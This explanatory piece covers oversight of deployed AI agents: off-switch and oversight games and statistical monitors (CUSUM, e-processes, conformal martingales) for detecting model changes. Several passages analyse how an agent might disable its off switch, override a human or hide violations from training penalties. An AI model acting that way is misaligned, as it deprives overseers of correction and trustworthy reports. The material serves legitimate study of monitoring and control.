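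The inspector has to keep checking after the violations stop. At the shop, a $5 check that would prevent a $100 loss pays for itself only if more than 5% of claims are false. A team that decided day by day would stop checking when false claims fell below that rate, and the false claims would return. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the team checks 10% of claims and 5% of all claims are false. Raising the violator's loss when caught from 9 to 99 cuts the share of claims checked to 1%, but 5% of claims are still false. The team can do better by committing to check slightly more than 10% of claims.

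Imperfect reviewers have to check more. If a check catches only half of violations, the share that has to be checked rises from 10% to 20%. The exhausted reviewer in Turan's model catches only 20% of violations, so the share rises to 50%, and the extra work would tire the reviewer further.

The calculation also assumes that the violator weighs the penalty against the gain, which is more plausible for a dishonest customer than for the shop's agent. If the agent misreads the refund policy, it hasn't chosen to break a rule and a penalty won't deter it. Even when a language model faces a choice, stating the costs may do little on its own, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found with Qwen3.5-9B. Developers can penalise violations during training instead, but a model can then score better by hiding them.

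### Why an agent might leave its off switch alone

An agent with a fixed goal will usually achieve less of that goal if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) how uncertainty about the goal can remove this reason. In their game, a robot wants what a human wants but isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

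Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its planned action is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately has an expected value of 2, and switching off has a value of 0. If the human knows which is true and chooses correctly, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. In general, if U is the action's value to the human,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

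Suppose a robot can either decide alone whether to take an action or wait for a human to review it and allow it or switch the robot off. The value of the information from the review is the value of waiting minus the value of the best the robot can do alone. This difference is zero if the robot is certain that the action is good, and then even a small loss from waiting gives it a reason to disable the off switch.

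Human error reduces the gain too. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting in this example is worth 6 − 10e, so e must be below 40% for waiting to be better than acting. If the robot is 90% sure its action is good, e must be below 10%. With these equal stakes, the robot gains by deferring only when it is more likely than the human to be wrong. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for many other patterns of human error and also finds that deferral depends on the agent's confidence in itself and in the human.

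### When asking is a shared decision

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to tasks with many steps. At each step the agent either acts alone or asks, while the human either trusts the agent or oversees it. The human can change the action only if the agent asks and the human oversees. In the main version, both receive the same score, which falls sharply after an unsafe action and slightly with each request or act of oversight. For a single step where oversight always prevents the harm, the earlier rule for when an agent should ask still applies, with the penalty for overseeing added to the penalty for asking. In one experiment the penalty was 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing, so by this rule it would be worth asking about any risk above 0.4%.

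Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, the human never loses when the agent gains by acting alone instead of asking. The conditions hold when both have the same score, though the result is unsurprising in that case. If private interests change each side's score by at most κ per step, the human's loss is at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99 this bound is 400κ, so the guarantee is loose even when the conflict of interest is small.

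They also prove that a safe policy with the least possible oversight exists, and that neither side can improve on it without giving up safety. But it is also an equilibrium for the agent never to ask and the human never to oversee. If the human always trusts the agent, asking carries a penalty and changes nothing, and the same is true of overseeing an agent that never asks. Training therefore has to find the safe policy rather than this other equilibrium.

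It did so in their tests. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one playing the human, learned from 114 scenarios about using tools such as smart locks and payment services. On 30 new scenarios, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the model playing the human oversaw 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones. The researchers designed the scenarios so that asking and overseeing together always avoided the violation, so the tests can't show how well people would judge the same requests.

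A request is also less useful if the human doesn't know what it means. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that plans to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. The shelf has a 30% chance of being unsound, and only the robot, not its operator, can detect whether it is. By the operator's values, the grab is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, which averages to +49.

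An operator who relies on that average will let the robot continue even if it asks. Asking would lower the payoff by 100 without changing the operator's decision, so the robot doesn't ask, and the load may fall when the shelf is unsound. If the operator instead treats a request as a warning that the shelf is unsound, they will stop the grab. Tong calculates that this arrangement gains 96 on average, even though the robot assigns only a 50% probability to the operator having these values. If the robot also asked about sound shelves, its requests would be less informative.

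### Objections to the off-switch result

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why an uncertain agent might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain of learning what people actually prefer. The inequality above applies to an agent that maximises expected value, but an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can sometimes prefer not to learn.

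The human may also be a poor guide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises work by Milli and colleagues, who showed that an agent can sometimes serve an imperfectly rational person better by inferring what they want than by obeying them. In the earlier example, if the robot is 90% sure and the human errs 20% of the time, acting is worth 8 and waiting is worth 7. But if the robot is overconfident and the true chance that it is right is 60%, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 4. Whether the robot should override the human depends on whether its confidence is calibrated, which it can't determine from its own estimate.

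Ryan Carey's objection, which *The Veto Variable* also describes, concerns an agent that starts with false beliefs about human values or rationality. If the agent assigns zero probability to its action being harmful, no command can change that belief, and it will treat an attempt to switch it off as a human mistake. Overman and Bayati also cite a result by Garber and colleagues that even an agent with the right goals can resist shutdown if it has information the human lacks.

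One reply is that an explicit request carries more information than these models include. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) distinguishes an agent's general preferences about its off switch from its preferences after someone has asked it to stop. The request is a credible signal of what that person wants, so an agent that cares about human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent between obeying and evading it. This answers the objection only for agents that care about those preferences and understand the request.

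Another reply is to stop relying on uncertainty alone. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a game in which the agent can defer, block its shutdown or cause it, and looks for preferences that keep the agent from blocking or causing it. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one consideration to outweigh any finite amount of another. Overman and Bayati describe a related proposal by Nayebi that ranks the agent's goals in strict order and doesn't require the agent to be unsure of them. An agent with such a ranking could accept shutdown even when confident that the human was wrong, but developers would have to train the ranking into it reliably.

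The shop doesn't have to rely on the agent's motives when making its most serious decisions. Turan distinguishes a guard that an agent is set up to consult from one that controls the agent's access to files, networks and other tools. If the payment system rejects any refund above $500 without an employee's code, the agent can't skip the review by deciding not to ask. But the employee still has to read the case before entering the code, and may read it less carefully after approving forty others that morning.

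## How does a control chart show that a deployed model has changed?

The shop rents the model behind its agent from an AI company, which may update the model without announcing it. *Silent Updates* (2026) cites several studies that found substantial unannounced changes in commercial models. An employee who reviews refunds one at a time could easily miss such a change, because an updated agent may make the same kinds of mistake as before, only more often. A control chart can reveal the increase by tracking the error rate over time.

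Suppose the agent also answers 1,000 questions a day about deliveries, and 5% of its answers are normally wrong. Each day an employee picks 100 answers at random and checks them against the carrier's records. The team wants to know as soon as possible if the error rate rises to 10%.

### Shewhart's limits

Shewhart set his limits three standard deviations above and below the normal average. If a model normally gets 5% of its answers wrong and 100 answers are checked each day, the standard deviation of the daily error rate is √(0.05 × 0.95/100), or about 2.2 percentage points. The upper limit is therefore 11.5%, and a day with 12 or more errors raises an alarm.

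Chance alone produces such a day about once every 234 days. The average run length is the average number of observations before an alarm. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a software company's guide, gives the usual figure of 370 observations between false alarms for measurements that follow a bell curve. The shop's figure differs because the team uses only the upper limit and small error counts don't follow a bell curve exactly.

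If the error rate doubles to 10%, each day has a 30% chance of an alarm, so the average wait for one is 3.4 days. If the rate rises only to 7%, the average wait is 21 days. The team compares each day's errors with the limit separately, so nine errors on Monday, ten on Tuesday and eleven on Wednesday raise no alarm, even though 30 errors in 300 answers is twice the normal number.

For a given false alarm rate, Shewhart's chart has the best chance of catching a change at the moment it happens. But it loses information by ignoring earlier observations, as Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in their survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*. With the same false alarm rate, a chart that accumulates evidence and is designed to detect a rise to 7% would do so in about nine days instead of 21.

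### The cumulative sum chart

E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart in 1954. It keeps a running total of log-likelihood ratios. If the chart is set to detect a rise in a model's error rate from 5% to 10%, a wrong answer adds ln 2, or 0.693, because it is twice as probable at the higher rate. A correct answer is slightly less probable at the higher rate, so it changes the total by ln(0.90/0.95), or −0.054. One wrong answer therefore offsets about 13 correct ones.

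The tally never falls below zero. After case t it is

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ln[p₁(x_t)/p₀(x_t)]),

where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of the result x_t before and after the change. Without the reset at zero, ten good days would take the tally to about −17. If the agent then got worse, some 800 checked answers would go by before the tally was back at zero. With the reset, a long good record can't delay the alarm.

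The alarm sounds when the tally reaches a threshold h. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, he judged this rule in 1971 by its worst-case expected delay, while requiring an average of at least γ observations before a false alarm. He proved that CUSUM with h = ln γ approaches the best possible delay as γ grows. *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) credits Moustakides with proving in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal on Lorden's criterion when its threshold gives exactly the permitted false alarm rate. These proofs assume independent observations and known probabilities before and after the change.

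A threshold of ln 10,000, or 9.21, guarantees an average of at least 10,000 checked answers before a false alarm. The actual average here is more than half a million, so the team could simulate the chart to find a lower threshold that still gives an average of 10,000 and roughly halves the detection delay.

A false alarm can come well before the average run length. If the average is 10,000 answers, the chance of a false alarm within the first 1,050 is about 10%. A CUSUM chart that runs long enough will raise a false alarm, whereas an e-process can limit the chance of ever raising one.

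### How long detection takes

At a 10% error rate, each checked answer adds 0.1 × 0.693 − 0.9 × 0.054 to the tally on average, or about 0.021. This is the KL divergence of the new behaviour from the old one, in natural-log units called nats. The detection delay is roughly

threshold ÷ KL divergence = 9.21/0.0207 ≈ 450 labelled cases.

At 100 checks a day, this takes four and a half days, during which the agent gives customers about 450 wrong answers instead of the usual 225.

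Raising the threshold from ln 10,000 to ln 100,000 makes false alarms rarer and adds only about 110 cases to the delay. Smaller changes take much longer to detect. For a rise from 5% to 7%, the KL divergence is only 0.0038, and the delay is about 2,450 cases even with a chart designed for that change.

Rare harms are even harder to detect. If serious harm rises from 1 to 2 in 100,000 cases, the KL divergence is about 0.0000039 nats and detection takes about 2.4 million labelled cases, or six and a half years at 1,000 cases a day. About 48 people will have suffered the harm by then, close to the 45 wrong answers the employee would see before an alarm in the delivery example. Whenever the rate of a fairly rare event doubles, the alarm comes after a similar number of events, so rarer events take more cases to detect. A company with ten million conversations a day could collect 2.4 million cases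 in six hours, but it would need accurate labels for all of them.

The formula gives the delay for a monitor that uses the true likelihood ratio. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measures how much longer real detectors take. It uses 2,700 answers written by language models. Human annotators had marked hallucinations, meaning passages unfaithful to the source material, in 943 of them. With 33 measurements per token, the estimated KL divergence was 3.5 nats. If the detector may raise one false alarm per 100 correct tokens, the shortest possible delay is ln 100/3.5, or 1.3 tokens.

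His best detectors took an average of 11 to 13 tokens to flag a hallucination, and they caught fewer than a third of them. If each missed hallucination is counted as detected at the end of the answer, the average delay rises to between 56 and 66 tokens. The delay is long mainly because the detector's score captured only 0.78 of the 3.5 nats, which by itself raises the expected delay to 5.9 tokens. Rescaling the score can't recover the missing information. The permitted false alarm rate was also high, at roughly one per answer, with answers averaging about 120 tokens.

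### Tests on medical and image models

When a measurement roughly follows a bell curve, the team can replace the likelihood ratio with a simpler increment. Each day it adds z − k to the tally, where z is how many standard deviations the day's result is above the baseline. A second tally tracks falls. In the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) recommends setting k to half the change the chart should detect.

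Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models*, tested this version on a model that looks for breast cancer in mammograms. They simulated days of 100 examinations each, all of patients without cancer, and after 60 days applied a filter that removed noise from the images. The filter raised the model's specificity, the share of cancer-free examinations it correctly cleared, from 83.7% to 87.6%. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times with different samples. In a separate simulation, they lowered a classifier's AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks cases, from 0.86 to 0.83.

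| Change | k | Threshold | Average days to detect | Average days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC falls by 0.6 standard deviations | 0.6 | 4 | 26 | 468 |
| AUROC falls by 0.6 standard deviations | 1 | 4 | 160 | 1,038 |
| AUROC falls by 0.6 standard deviations | 1 | 5 | 387 | 9,935 |
| Specificity rises by 1.6 standard deviations | 0.5 | 4 | 3.1 | 285 |
| Specificity rises by 1.6 standard deviations | 0.5 | 5 | 4.1 | 990 |
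| Specificity rises by 1.6 standard deviations | 1 | 4 | 7.1 | 14,979 |

For a change of 0.6 standard deviations, the recommended k is 0.3. With k = 1, the tally tends to fall even after the change, so the alarm sounds only after a run of unusually bad days. The shop's chart has the same weakness. It is designed to detect a rise to 10%, and its tally climbs on average only if the error rate is above 7.2%, so the agent could stay at 7% for months without an alarm.

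The false alarm figures for the mammograms are extrapolations, because each run had only 60 normal days. The chart also detected an improvement in specificity. The researchers monitored specificity because the data contained few cancers, so their chart couldn't show whether the same filter made the model miss more cancers.

If a model states probabilities, a chart can test whether they match what happens. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, designed a CUSUM chart that needs only the predictions and the outcomes. It compares each prediction p with an adjusted version,

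g(p) = δp^γ / [δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ].

With δ = 1 and γ = 1/2, a prediction of 90% becomes 75%. The tally then rises by ln(0.25/0.10), or 0.92, when a 90% prediction fails and falls by 0.18 when one comes true, so it climbs if the model is overconfident.

The chart needs limits that change from case to case, because a 90% prediction can move the tally much further than a 50% one. For each new case, the researchers simulate thousands of outcomes, assuming the predictions are right, and set the limit so that only a chosen small fraction of the simulated tallies exceed it. In simulations with a target of 200 time points between false alarms, these dynamic limits produced false alarms 205 to 234 time points apart on average. When the predictions were miscalibrated in the way the chart was designed to detect, the chart took an average of 14 to 43 time points to signal.

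Franck and colleagues also trained an image classifier to tell vehicles from animals, leaving planes and birds out of its training data. The chart raised no alarm during 8,000 images of familiar types. When the researchers then showed the classifier only planes and birds, the chart raised an alarm after 47 images. The test favoured detection because the researchers had calibrated the classifier on the images it would be monitored on, the correct label for every image was available immediately, and the new types arrived all at once. Detection could have taken longer if the new types had appeared occasionally among familiar images.

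The direction of the change mattered too. Franck and colleagues ran four charts on the same images. The charts for overconfidence and for vehicles being more common than predicted raised alarms, but the charts for the opposite changes did not. An overseer who doesn't know which change to expect can run all four and raise each threshold by ln 4 to keep the combined false alarm rate about the same. In the delivery example, that would add only about 67 cases to the delay.

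### When a model changes its own results

Suppose a hospital's model predicts that a patient is likely to be readmitted within 30 days. The doctor arranges a follow-up appointment, and the patient stays well. The warning was useful, but it counts as a wrong prediction in the record.

In *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) simulated this problem to compare CUSUM charts of three quantities: the overall share of the model's positive and negative predictions that came true, the same share within particular groups of patients, and whether the predicted probabilities were too extreme in any group. For each quantity, they compared data from doctors who were free to choose the treatment with data from a trial that assigned it at random, with odds favouring the model's recommendation.

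To correct for the choice of treatment, the charts of correct predictions give more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for someone like them. If only 10% of a certain kind of patient go without a follow-up, each of those patients counts as ten. The method fails if every patient of that kind gets a follow-up, which becomes more likely when doctors trust an accurate model. When doctors choose the treatments themselves, the team also needs a preliminary period to learn how often they choose each one. The chart of predicted probabilities needs neither the weights nor the preliminary period, but it still requires records of everything that affects both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome.

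The researchers changed the patients' readmission risks by 10 or 20 percentage points after 500 time points. The change applied either to patients with a follow-up or to those without, and either across the whole population or only within a subgroup making up 35% or 40% of it. They set each chart's limits for a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 time points.

A chart that ignored the doctors' influence performed inconsistently. It detected the change fastest when all patients were affected, partly because the model's apparent accuracy had already dropped when doctors began using it, but it was among the slowest in some other settings. Among the corrected charts, the one for predicted probabilities consistently had the most power, and its advantage tended to be larger when the change was small or affected fewer patients.

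Random assignment sped up detection when the change affected patients with a follow-up, but slowed it when the change affected patients without one, because the trial had fewer of those patients. All these results come from one simulated model and simulated doctors, so a hospital would have to repeat the comparison under its own conditions before choosing a chart.

### Baselines and case mix

A chart with a wrong baseline can mislead from the start. If the team estimates the normal error rate from 200 answers, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. The sample could show 5% when the true rate is 8%, and the chart would climb to an alarm although the model had not changed. With 2,000 answers, the standard error falls to about half a point. Prathapan and colleagues note that a hospital would need an initial period of normal operation to set its baseline, and it is hard to confirm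 that the period was normal if the model was already failing.

More data from one system may not be enough to set a reliable baseline if healthy systems differ from one another. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) monitored three training runs of a small language model, using a measure of how many independent directions its internal representations occupy. The measure varied within a run by a standard deviation of 0.5, but the three healthy runs were at 812.9, 813.1 and 814.2. A baseline from any two runs led to a false alarm on the third, even with thresholds of 12 to 20 standard deviations. Real faults raised alarms within 60 training steps, while the false alarms took at least 140. The shop should therefore collect a new baseline whenever it changes models. Letting the baseline follow the agent automatically would be easier but could hide a slow decline.

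The agent's error rate can rise because the questions change, even if the agent doesn't. Suppose the agent gets 4% of ordinary delivery questions wrong and 14% of gift questions. If gift questions make up 10% of the total, its overall error rate is 5%. If their share rises to 60% before Christmas, the error rate doubles to 10%.

Risk adjustment deals with this by comparing each result with the error rate expected for that kind of case. Steiner and colleagues used it in 2000 for a CUSUM chart of surgical deaths, and Franck and colleagues' chart generalises theirs. If the chart is designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death, a death adds 0.67 to the tally when the patient's risk was 2%, but only 0.36 when it was 40%. The shop could use a similar chart to check whether the agent has got worse. It should also keep the unadjusted chart, because customers are still receiving twice as many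 wrong answers.

### Dependence and late labels

A broken tracking page may cause several wrong answers at once. Suppose the checked answers come in groups of five that are all right or all wrong. If the chart counts each answer separately, the average run between false alarms falls from more than half a million answers to under 2,000 at the same threshold of ln 10,000. The dynamic limits described above wouldn't prevent this, because the simulation draws each outcome independently. The team could count each fault once, or model how one result depends on earlier ones, as Xie proposes for language models.

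Late labels add directly to the detection delay. If the shop learned about wrong answers only from payment disputes six weeks later, detection would take about 46 days instead of four and a half. The agent would give around 4,600 wrong answers in that time.

The team could use proxy labels instead, such as verdicts from a second model that reads every answer immediately. Suppose this model flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones. When the agent's error rate rises from 5% to 10%, the share of answers flagged rises from 8.75% to 12.5%. The KL divergence falls to 0.0079, so detection takes about 1,170 cases instead of 450. But the second model can check all 1,000 answers a day, so the alarm comes after little more than a day. However, if the second model started flagging 9% of correct answers, the share flagged would also rise to about 12.5%, even though the agent hadn't changed.

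A proxy can also miss the failure completely. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested three older models on 100-turn conversations that required tracking things such as a budget or warehouse stock. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns, though the questions got no harder. The internal coherence of the replies and the agreement between repeated answers fell far less, and the wording of repeated answers became more alike. A model that has miscounted the stock can give fluent, consistent replies based on the wrong count.

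Şenol applied CUSUM and four other detectors to these signals, and none gave a reliable early warning across models. The main version averaged the last twenty turns, so the models had already lost most of their accuracy by its first reading. Accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher when the models received a verified summary of the current stock or budget instead of the whole conversation. The shop's agent could likewise check each parcel's status in the carrier's system every time, instead of relying on what it told the customer earlier.

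## How can a monitor be checked continuously without raising too many false alarms?

The shop's team will want to look at the agent's results every morning, and again whenever a customer complains. A CUSUM chart allows this but will eventually raise a false alarm. Before taking a drastic step such as switching the agent off, the team may want to limit the chance of ever getting a false alarm. An ordinary statistical test limits this chance only if the team looks once, at a sample whose size it chose beforehand.

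### Why repeated looks add false alarms

If the team tests each day's results separately with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten days is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Pooling the data only partly solves the problem. Suppose the team collects data in equal batches and, after each batch, tests all the data so far for a change in either direction, again at the 5% level. The chance of a false alarm is about 19% over ten batches and about 32% over fifty, and it approaches 100% as the number of batches grows. This happens because the estimate drifts up and down as data arrive, and the team raises an alarm the first time it drifts too far.

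Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated continuous checking with an ordinary confidence bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. The bound had that error rate when it was calculated once, but when they recalculated it as data accumulated, the share of simulations in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

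The usual correction divides the permitted error among the looks. The team could use half of the 5% on the first look, a quarter on the second and so on, but it would have only 0.005% for the tenth and would miss almost everything. A more gradual division works better, though in Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations it was still less sensitive than a method based on betting, because such corrections ignore how much successive tests have in common.

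### Testing by betting

Suppose the shop allows the agent to fail in at most 1% of cases. An imaginary bettor starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the true failure rate is 3%. Each failure multiplies the stake by 0.03/0.01 = 3, and each success multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. Three failures in ten cases bring the stake to 3³ × 0.98⁷, or about 23.

If the true rate is exactly 1%, the bet is fair, since the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.98 = 1. If the rate is lower, the bettor loses on average. A large stake is therefore evidence that the agent fails too often. Jean Ville proved in 1939 how strong this evidence is. For a nonnegative stake M that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average,

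P(M ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c.

To see why, suppose the bettor stops as soon as the stake reaches 20. If that happened more than 5% of the time, the average final stake would exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1, the starting stake, which is impossible in a fair game. The team can therefore check the stake after every case indefinitely, raise an alarm at 20, and have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The three failures in ten cases are enough for an alarm. The alarm doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the agent has got worse, because that chance also depends on how often agents get worse.

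The bettor's stake is an e-process. The term covers any nonnegative running measure whose average is at most 1 when nothing is wrong, whenever the team decides to stop. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use a more general bet that allows for partial failures. After a loss z between 0 and 1, the stake is multiplied by

1 + λ(z − ε),

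where ε is the permitted average loss and λ is the size of the bet. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 2.02, this gives the shop's multipliers of 3 and 0.98. The bettor may change λ at any time, using everything seen so far, but must set it before seeing the next result.

The guarantee holds even if the cases are dependent, as long as the next case has an expected loss of at most ε whatever has happened before. A broken tracking page that causes five failures in a row violates this condition, so an alarm would be justified even if the long-run failure rate were still 1%.

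A poorly chosen bet makes the monitor slow. If the true rate is 3%, the shop's stake reaches 20 after roughly 230 cases. At 2% it takes about 1,500, and below 1.8% the stake tends to shrink even when the agent is over its limit. The total of several fair bets is also fair, so the shop can reduce this problem by dividing its initial stake equally among bets on 1.5%, 2% and 3%. A true rate of 1.5% would then raise an alarm after about 3,700 cases, but a true rate of 3% would take about 40 cases longer to detect.

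Unlike the CUSUM chart, the stake has no reset, so a long good record delays the alarm. After 1,000 cases with ten failures, a rise in the failure rate to 3% takes about 930 cases to detect instead of 230. An e-detector avoids this delay by starting a new bet with every case and adding up the stakes, but it gives a weaker guarantee. An alarm level of 20 guarantees only that the average number of cases before a false alarm is at least 20. To guarantee an average of at least 10,000, the team has to set the level at 10,000.

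### What exchangeability buys

Conformal prediction needs only past cases and the assumption that they are exchangeable with the new one, whereas the shop's bet needs a permitted failure rate. Suppose the agent predicts delivery times, and the team has the errors of 99 past predictions. If the next delivery is exchangeable with those, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from smallest to largest among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest past error. If that past error was two days, the agent can tell the customer "Thursday, give or take two days" and be right at least 90% of the time.

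The team doesn't need to know how the model works or what distribution its errors follow. But the 90% is an average over all deliveries, so if 5% of parcels go to remote islands, the interval could be wrong for every one of them.

The same ranking gives each new case a conformal p-value, which is roughly the share of cases with errors at least as large. For exchangeable data, successive p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so nobody can expect to profit by betting on them. A conformal martingale is the running stake of someone who makes such bets. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple bet on small p-values that multiplies the stake by 1.5 − p. A delivery with a p-value of 0.02 multiplies it by 1.48, and eight in a row raise a stake of 1 to about 23. If the monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20, the chance of it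 ever raising a false alarm is again at most 5%, by Ville's inequality.

A conformal martingale tests for departures from exchangeability, which may not harm customers, and it can miss harmful changes that leave the cases exchangeable. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a classifier that lost more than 10% of its accuracy when one class grew from 25% to 75% of cases. When the change was present from the first case, the martingale didn't detect it, because all the cases came from the same altered distribution. When the change came after 100 normal cases, the martingale detected it in some runs but missed it in many others. It also behaved similarly under harmless and harmful slow drifts.

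### Monitoring harm instead of change

Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor the model's error rate. They calculate an upper confidence bound on the rate before deployment and a lower confidence bound on its average since deployment, and raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. The lower bound stays valid however often it is checked. For example, if the upper bound is 7.5% and the tolerance is five percentage points, they raise an alarm only when the lower bound exceeds 12.5%.

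One test used a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Of the distortions tested, only moving the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, though it is arguably the mildest to a person. On another set of images, only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently raised an alarm.

The method can handle gradual drift by tracking the average error rate since deployment, but that average responds slowly. Suppose the agent gives 10,000 answers with a 5% error rate and then starts getting 20% wrong. The average reaches 10% only after another 5,000 answers, even if the team measures every error correctly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also compares the average risk since deployment with a nominal level. Timans and colleagues instead set a limit on the expected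 loss of every case, though their stake can also shrink during a good period.

Timans and colleagues run one bet for each setting of a model's decision threshold. At the shop, this threshold could be the confidence below which the agent must ask a person. They mark a setting as unreliable if its stake reaches 1/δ, where δ is the permitted chance of a false alarm. This limit on false alarms holds for each setting over time, but not for all settings together. With 20 acceptable settings and δ = 5%, the team should expect up to one false alarm. Raising the stake needed for an alarm from 20 to 400 would keep the overall chance at 5% but roughly double the detection delay.

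### Monitoring without labels

These methods need the correct answer for each case they use, even if it arrives late. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) instead use a second model to predict the size of the first model's error. They use labelled data to choose a threshold for the predicted error above which most cases have large actual errors, and raise an alarm if the share of new cases above that threshold rises too far.

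The second model doesn't have to predict errors accurately, as long as it usually ranks large errors above small ones. Amoukou and colleagues trained models on four datasets, including house prices and bicycle hire, after removing most or all examples of a particular group. They then gradually reintroduced that group. The error predictors explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, but still identified 40% to 90% of the large ones. Usually fewer than a quarter of the cases they flagged had small errors, though in some tests as many as 40% did.

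The limit on false alarms is guaranteed only if, on average since deployment, cases that are flagged despite having small errors are no more common than in the original data. The team can't check this without labels. The condition fails if the shop's second model starts flagging 9% of correct answers instead of 5%. The method can also miss a change in what counts as correct. If the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14 and nobody updates the agent, customers' messages look the same, so the predicted errors don't change.

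### Working out what has changed

WATCH modifies the conformal martingale to adjust for changes in the mix of cases. Suppose gift questions made up 10% of the calibration data but now make up 60% of new cases. WATCH would count each gift question in the calibration data six times and each other question 0.44 times before calculating the p-values. It estimates these weights by training a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones. If the agent handles both kinds of question as well as before, the new p-values should look ordinary and the stake should stay low.

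A second martingale tracks only the inputs, and its rise triggers the reweighting. If both martingales rise, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting to work, but if only the main one rises, the relation between inputs and correct answers has probably changed.

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on images with altered brightness. An ordinary conformal martingale raised an alarm after a mild change, while WATCH raised one only when the change was severe and 30% of the images were still clean. They also measured how many cases it took, on average, to detect a harmful change in the relation between inputs and answers, and compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's methods.

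| Data | WATCH, 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | Error tracking, same limit | WATCH with restarts, average of 20,000 cases between false alarms | Error tracking with restarts, same average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was more than three times as fast under the stricter guarantee, but with restarts it was clearly faster on only one dataset. Conformal martingales did badly in Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, but the two sets of results are compatible. WATCH had calibration data from before the change, whereas the hardest simulated cases had little or no normal data, or a slow drift.

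The first four versions of *WATCH* also left out a condition that its main theorem needs. Each new case may depend on which cases came before it, but not on their order. At the shop, this condition fails if a customer's next message depends on which of the last two attempts the agent refused. Prinster and colleagues corrected the omission and state that their experiments are unaffected.

When the data are texts or images, the team may not know what kind of change to look for. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns this as the data arrive. Before each new case, the monitor picks a point when a change might have occurred and trains a classifier to tell earlier cases from later ones. It then bets that the classifier will give the next case a higher score than it gives the calibration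 data on average. One version uses a language model to propose yes-or-no questions that might distinguish the two groups.

In one test, Zhou and colleagues raised the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned the atmosphere from 52% to 88%. The version with a language model detected the change fastest and found the right question. A fixed monitor was slower even though its designers already knew the topic, apparently because the example texts they had written represented the topic poorly.

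The researchers also monitored AI-drafted notes at the University of California, San Francisco, and doctors' edits to them, before and after a known update to the AI system. The adaptive monitors were again faster than the fixed ones. The language model's questions suggested that after the update, doctors restructured the notes less and removed less unnecessary text. Many doctors also reported that the notes had improved, so the monitor had correctly detected a change that nobody needed to reverse.

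These tests all used only 30 calibration cases. False alarms were about as rare as intended, but the proof guarantees this only as the calibration set grows without limit. If a phrase occurs in half of all notes, its frequency in a sample of 30 has a standard error of nine percentage points. A monitor that kept betting on that phrase could win steadily just because the sample was unusual, even if the notes had not changed.

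### Stopping an agent that is going to fail

An agent may take dozens of steps before it produces an answer, and a team could save money by stopping a run that is going to fail. Developers use verifiers, models that score a run after each step, to estimate its chance of success. Stopping a run when its score falls below some level doesn't keep false alarms rare, even if the score is calibrated.

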